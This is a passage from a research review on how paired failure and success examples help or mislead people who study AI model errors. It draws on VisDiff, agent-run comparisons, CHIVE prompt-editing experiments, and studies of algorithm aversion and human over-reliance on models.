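VisDiff, introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does the same for images. Software captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. The system repeats this with other images, and CLIP then ranks the proposals by how well each separates the two full sets.

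The researchers tested VisDiff on 150 pairs of image sets with a known difference. A description scored 1 if it matched this difference and 0.5 if it partly matched.

| Difficulty | Example | First description | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | SUVs or sedans on the road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | People doing yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |

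A model's failures and successes rarely differ this cleanly, so the researchers imitated messier data by swapping some of the images between the sets in 50 of the hard pairs. When they swapped 30% of the images, the score for the first description fell from 63% to 49%.

Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare photographs that two standard image classifiers had both mislabelled with photographs that they had labelled correctly. The two highest-ranking descriptions of the difference were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects", which suggested that the classifiers did worse when there were people in the picture.

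To test this, the researchers used an object detector to find photographs with people. They used only classes in which about half of the photographs included people. One classifier was right on 67.2% of photographs with people and 70.0% of those without. The other was right on 68.8% and 72.3%.

The hypothesis is therefore true, but it explains very little. By Johnson and colleagues' formula, the gaps would be less than 0.02, a tenth of their threshold. The hypothesis may have ranked highly because VisDiff pooled photographs from many classes. If objects that people often hold or wear are hard to recognise anyway, people will appear in many of the errors even when their presence makes no difference. Limiting the test to balanced classes would remove much of that effect.

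### Failed and successful agent runs

The same problem affects tools that compare the runs of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as fixing a bug. Many of these tools use a language model to find out why some runs failed. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to compare a failed run with a successful one, find "the EARLIEST decision point" where they diverged, and state a general rule that explains the difference. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar prompt to get a step-by-step comparison of both the actions and the reasoning.

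In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), a language model compares failed and successful runs in place of the user. The earliest difference between two runs is easy to find, but it may have nothing to do with the failure. As safeguards, the prompt requires the language model to state whether each behaviour appears in failed runs, successful runs or both, and to give an explanation specific enough for a new run to contradict.

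The length of a run shows how a comparison of failures with successes can go wrong. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) started from the plausible hypothesis that failed runs take more steps because the agent gets stuck. Earlier results seemed to confirm this, with failed runs between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) points out that such comparisons pool easy and hard tasks. When it compared runs on the same task, the successful ones were longer. These invented figures show how both results can be true:

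| | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 80 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard task | 20 | 62 | 80 | 60 |
| Both tasks | 100 | 30 | 100 | 52 |

On each task, successful runs are two steps longer than failed ones. When the tasks are pooled, failed runs are 22 steps longer, because most of them come from the hard task. Someone who acted on the pooled result might stop long runs early and prevent some of the successes.

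*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports this reversal as a finding from 9,374 runs, and adds that gathering context and checking the work separated successes from failures. However, the runs on a given task came from different agents, so a better agent may simply take more steps. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. It found that runs were more likely to succeed if they kept to the usual route to a solution. The paper treats keeping to that route as a cause of success, which assumes that nothing else differed systematically between the runs.

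A tool that pairs failures with successes has reason to hold as much constant as possible within each pair. Two runs of a model at one task can give a failure and a success, but an image classifier normally gives the same output for the same photograph every time. The closest substitute is to pair the photograph with an edited copy.

Successful runs can also be poor examples. *Failure as a Process* cites research on "Lucky Passes", in which an agent succeeds by fragile trial and error. If a Lucky Pass is the success in a pair, the user may learn the wrong lesson. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) relies on successes even more heavily. It trains software only on successful runs, then uses that software to find the steps that caused a run to fail.

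### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that tests explanations of a language model's behaviour with experiments. It works in four steps:

1. It runs the model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. A second language model, the investigator, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
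3. The investigator edits the prompt, runs the model again and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It does this 5 to 15 times to isolate the cause.
4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a random-number function whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It wrongly described the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake. The original and edited prompts form a very close failure–success pair because only the names differ.

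The researchers trust these measurements more than the explanations. They expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they use only the measured results to evaluate other methods.

One such evaluation tested three tools that read a language model's internal activity. Another AI saw a conversation and a proposed edit to it, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the AI's predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

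### Is it harder to find a hypothesis or to choose one?

Some researchers recommend such tools for generating hypotheses, even if their output is not reliable enough to settle which hypothesis is right. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that people need them for that purpose. They returned to four case studies from an earlier paper that three of them had co-written, in which one of these tools was used to find the causes of puzzling behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for the five most likely explanations.

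| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

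The published cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 attempts and among the first three in 74. Both models' training data ended before the case studies came out, so they could not have remembered the answers. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that distinguishing between hypotheses is an important skill to improve. They also expect a leading model could nearly always find an approximately correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses.

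The test is too small to establish this. It covered four behaviours, all with causes that someone had already found. The researchers knew these causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included hints. Someone also had to notice each behaviour and describe it accurately, which is a large part of the task when a model's errors have no obvious theme. The test did not measure how well the models could choose the right explanation from their own lists, so it cannot show that choosing is harder.

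The other systems provide some evidence on that question. Checking made a large difference to D5, which suggests that correct hypotheses were often on its list but hard to pick out. On hard image sets, VisDiff scored 61% with its first description and 80% with the best of its first five, so in a substantial share of cases it had a better description but ranked it too low. It missed the remaining 20 points because none of its first five descriptions fully matched. In those cases, it either never generated the right description or ranked it below fifth place.

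A long list of hypotheses also makes it harder to pick out the true ones. If a user tests 100 false hypotheses and accepts any result with *p* < 0.05, about five will pass by chance. D5's stricter threshold reduces the expected number to about 0.1, but it requires more data and will reject some true hypotheses. Each test also takes work. CHIVE needs 30 new responses for every edit, and Johnson and colleagues looked through up to 80 photographs for every hypothesis.

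This may be different for people, who usually consider far fewer than 100 explanations. A user who has thought only of gloves still needs other ideas, and a language model could suggest some, such as grass, uniforms, indoor light and small objects. The user would then need photographs that separate these possibilities, such as a glove on an indoor carpet under bright light. The success nearest to a failure may not be such a photograph, because a tool that selects for similarity does not take into account which hypotheses the user is trying to tell apart.

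## How can failure examples teach something false?

Even when every label is accurate, a user who studies a screen of failure–success pairs may think that the classifier fails far more often, or on a much wider range of photographs, than it does. They may even decide that one of its errors wasn't an error.

### When half the examples are failures

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 10,000 photographs, so it has 500 failures and 9,500 successes, and a tool shows 20 of each. A user who assumes these 40 photographs are a typical sample will conclude that the classifier is right half the time.

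The tool has shown 4% of the failures but only about 0.2% of the successes, so each failure was 19 times as likely to appear as each success. A user who knows this can divide the odds of failure on the screen (1 to 1) by 19 to get the true odds of 1 to 19, which is an error rate of 5%.

The same distortion affects hypotheses about where the classifier fails. Suppose the tool drew both sets of 20 at random, and 12 of the failures but only 3 of the successes show baseball equipment indoors. Each failure shown represents 25 failures in the collection, and each success represents 475 successes.

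| | Failures | Successes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, on the screen | 12 | 3 | 80% |
| Indoors, estimate for the collection | 300 | 1,425 | 17% |
| Elsewhere, on the screen | 8 | 17 | 32% |
| Elsewhere, estimate for the collection | 200 | 8,075 | 2% |

The user would be right that the classifier does worse indoors, but wrong that it usually fails there.

Even this correction fails when the examples are matched pairs. If the tool shows each indoor failure beside the most similar success, that success will probably be indoors too. About half of the indoor photographs shown will then be failures, whether the classifier's true error rate indoors is 5% or 60%.

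Experiments can mislead their participants in the same way, as Glasgow and colleagues' choice of difficult photographs may have done.

### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

People may turn away from a model after seeing its errors, even if they saw a fair sample of its work. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first, 361 people forecast business students' percentile rank among their classmates. One group began by making 15 forecasts for randomly chosen students and seeing the true results. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts, a third saw both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

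The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. But in each of the four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Their confidence ratings in the first study, from 1 to 5, show a similar pattern:

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own results | 3.17 | 2.47 |
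| The model's results | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who saw both sets of results were off by 27 percentiles on average, and the model was off by 23. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen its forecasts did, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies.

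They had some reason to be disappointed. A forecast earned $1 if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth, and the model would have earned an average of $1.78 on ten forecasts, so less than a fifth of its forecasts were that accurate. Anyone who had expected more from a "sophisticated" model was right to lower their confidence, but it was a mistake to prefer a forecaster that would have earned only $1.38.

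Later work suggests that this aversion has limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found in three studies that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. This does not necessarily contradict the 2015 result, in which seeing the model's errors caused the aversion. People in those 2015 studies who had not seen the model's forecasts also had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

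The aversion matters more when the user's alternative is worse than the model. A user who stops relying on Glasgow and colleagues' classifier loses little, because people label baseball photographs more accurately than it did, but someone who abandons a good forecasting model for their own guesses loses more.

### Printing the error rate beside the pairs

One remedy is to print the classifier's overall error rate next to the pairs. In the invented example, the tool would also need to print the error rate for indoor equipment, because a user who knows only that the classifier is right 95% of the time could still believe it nearly always fails indoors.

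Cabrera, Perer and Hong's participants benefited from such figures, but they were not looking at failure–success pairs, so the result does not show whether a printed rate can influence people more than a screen full of errors.

Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that correcting a user's estimate of how often a model fails may not change whether they use it. Their participants saw an unbiased sample, and most of those who saw both the model's results and a person's had evidence that the model was better. But these participants had to work out the comparison from 15 separate results, and a printed summary of the model's average error and a person's might be more persuasive.

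### Explaining failures that have no common cause

Showing people several failures and asking them to explain each one looked promising in the university-ranking experiment by Williams, Walker and Lombrozo, where a single rule accounted for every example. Two of those researchers also tested what happens when the pattern has exceptions.

In *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), 240 people learned to sort descriptions of ten vehicles into two made-up categories, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so anyone who memorised the colours could sort all ten. The categories also followed a pattern, with Dax vehicles suited to cold climates and Kez vehicles to warm ones. The pattern always held for half of the participants, but for the others the researchers picked two exceptions at random in each round. After every answer, participants learned the correct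 category, then either explained why the vehicle might belong to it or said aloud whatever they were thinking.

When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. The explainers were better at learning the features that fitted the pattern but worse at learning the colours. When the pattern always held, they learned slightly, but not significantly, faster than the others.

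A second experiment asked 164 people to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality were both good clues, but in one version each had two exceptions. In that version, people who explained the answers as they went along made more errors than people who only expected to explain them later. They made significantly more errors on the exceptions, including in the fifth and last round.

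If a tool prompts a classifier's user to explain three unrelated failures, the user might settle on "it fails indoors" because two of the three happen to show a room.

The harm may be smaller for that user than for the people sorting vehicles, who needed a perfect score. A rule that fits eight cases in ten is often good enough, and Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can help people learn a pattern from noisy observations. Ignoring exceptions does more harm when errors on those cases are serious. A tool could reduce the risk by asking for explanations only when a group of similar failures recurs, and by letting the user answer that there may be no pattern. Testing the hypothesis on new photographs would then show how many exceptions it has.

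### Problems that are easy for people

People also generalise from an AI's answers as they would from a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. A person who fails an easy problem probably has little ability, while a person who solves a hard one probably has a lot. These invented figures show how someone reasons if they apply that idea to an AI:

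| Result | Probability if the AI is strong | Probability if the AI is weak | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 to 1 for weak |
| Fails a hard problem | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 to 1 for weak |
| Solves an easy problem | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.2 to 1 for strong |
| Solves a hard problem | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 to 1 for strong |

The reasoning is sound only if problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average adult, but its failure rate was roughly a fifth regardless of how many people got a problem wrong.

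The 911 people who predicted the model's answers, however, gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. In the next stage, participants estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and revised their estimate. A failure lowered the estimate more if the failed problem was easy for people, and a success raised it more if the problem was hard. By the researchers' estimates, whether the problem was easy or hard changed the size of the revision by about 5 percentage points after a failure and 13 after a success. The success in a failure–success pair can therefore mislead too, if it makes the model look impressive. But the problem in the prediction task was always hard, so some participants may simply have generalised from one hard problem to another.

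Practice did not remove the effect. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether a person or an AI should attempt a problem, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. Someone who thinks of ability as a single scale will not find this policy, because they will expect an AI that beats people on hard problems to beat them on easy ones too.

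Dreyfuss and Raux tried a remedy in the same experiment. They presented the AI to half of the participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other half, they called the AI a "black box" and avoided human-like language.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

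Both differences were significant. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which changes helped, but a tool that shows failures can easily avoid giving the model a name and a personality.

Outside mathematics, people judged errors by how human they seemed. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but one as much less reasonable. Participants who saw the less reasonable answers lost more trust, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Fewer also went on to use the chatbot (1.3% compared with 3.3%), but that is only about 6 people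 compared with 15.

Most of Dewey's answers were useful, so its strangest mistakes were a poor guide to its quality. Failures would be a similarly poor guide to a model's quality if a tool picked them for being surprising, such as a clearly visible glove that the classifier missed. Such failures are the most likely to make users reconsider a hypothesis, but also to make them underrate the model.

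ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may fail on different problems, but the experiments are mainly evidence about people. A more recent paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), used 24 tasks in easy and difficult versions and also found that people expect too much of AI on the easy ones, where they overestimate the benefits of using it. The paper studied beliefs about efficiency and did not test what people infer from errors.

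### A stronger model that people use worse

In Vafa and colleagues' data, the topic of a question also affected how far people generalised. Software given both questions predicted fairly well whether people would revise their estimate (AUC 0.81), compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the model's answer had been right. The software predicted, for example, that a wrong answer about chemistry would make people doubt the model on metabolism.

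Vafa and colleagues show that such inferences can make a stronger model less useful. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Users of the weaker model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. Users of the stronger model see it solve multivariable problems, assume it can do all mathematics and give it all 300 questions. It gets only 200 (67%) right, although it can answer everything the weaker model can and more.

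A failure–success pair could correct this mistake by showing a multivariable problem that the model solved beside a single-variable problem that it got wrong. A tool that uses software like Vafa and colleagues' could look for such pairs in advance by predicting what people will conclude from each answer and then finding a case that contradicts that conclusion.

### When an error stops looking wrong

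People sometimes dismiss evidence against a hypothesis, as Chinn and Brewer's students did. Examples can also make the error look less serious. Suppose a classifier labels a soccer match "baseball", and the tool shows three baseball games with the same green field and similar uniforms. The user may start to feel that the label was nearly right.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, tested how people respond to such examples. They identified the features that mattered to a neural network and used them to find similar cases to explain each output. Participants rated how correct and reasonable individual outputs were, and how much they trusted the whole system. The examples affected only how participants judged the errors, making them seem less wrong.

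This is partly what an explanation is for. A user who learns that the soccer match resembles baseball games in the training data has a plausible hypothesis about the error, and may fairly call it reasonable. But the user would be wrong to become less sure that it was an error.

Experts can also talk themselves out of a correct answer. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked 11 physicians and 3 medical students to think aloud while they classified heartbeats with a model's help. The model sorted recordings of single beats into a normal class and three abnormal ones. It was right on 98.3% of its test data, but the researchers chose 12 beats for each display, deliberately including four that it got wrong.

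One display highlighted the parts of the recording that mattered most to the prediction. Another showed the 50 most similar beats in the training data, with their true classes. A third added an editor that let participants stretch or flatten the recording and run the model again.

| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 64% | 73% |
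| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlights, participants agreed with the model slightly more often when it was wrong. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the correct answer at some point and then found reasons to accept the model's. One physician first said a beat was not normal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then decided that its shape was normal.

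Participants could check the model's prediction for a new beat against its neighbours, the beats the model treated as similar. In one case, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the normal ones all had a small bump, called a P-wave, which the new beat and the abnormal neighbours lacked. The participant therefore correctly rejected the model's answer. But when the neighbours looked nothing like the new beat, participants could not tell why the model had grouped them together. They did not consider that the training data might contain too few beats of the new beat's class, although one class made up only 2.7% of the data.

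These percentages are rough because they come from 14 people and four wrong predictions per display, and Suresh and colleagues report no significance test for them. Participants also didn't know which predictions were wrong, whereas a failure–success pair marks the failure. A user who sees that mark is less likely to accept the wrong label but may still excuse the error, as Kenny and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

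Examples may work better if they show the model's record on similar cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people predicted incomes and classified short biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction made people follow wrong predictions more often. Other explanations showed two similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer, so people could see whether the AI had been wrong on a similar case. With these examples, people relied less on wrong predictions, and people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

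Most of these participants knew a lot about machine learning, and their tasks differed from those in Kenny and colleagues' study, so showing the true answers may not be why the results differ. Besides showing the true answers, a tool could ask users for their own answer before showing the model's. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which measures that made people slow down and think reduced their reliance on wrong predictions, although people liked using the system less.
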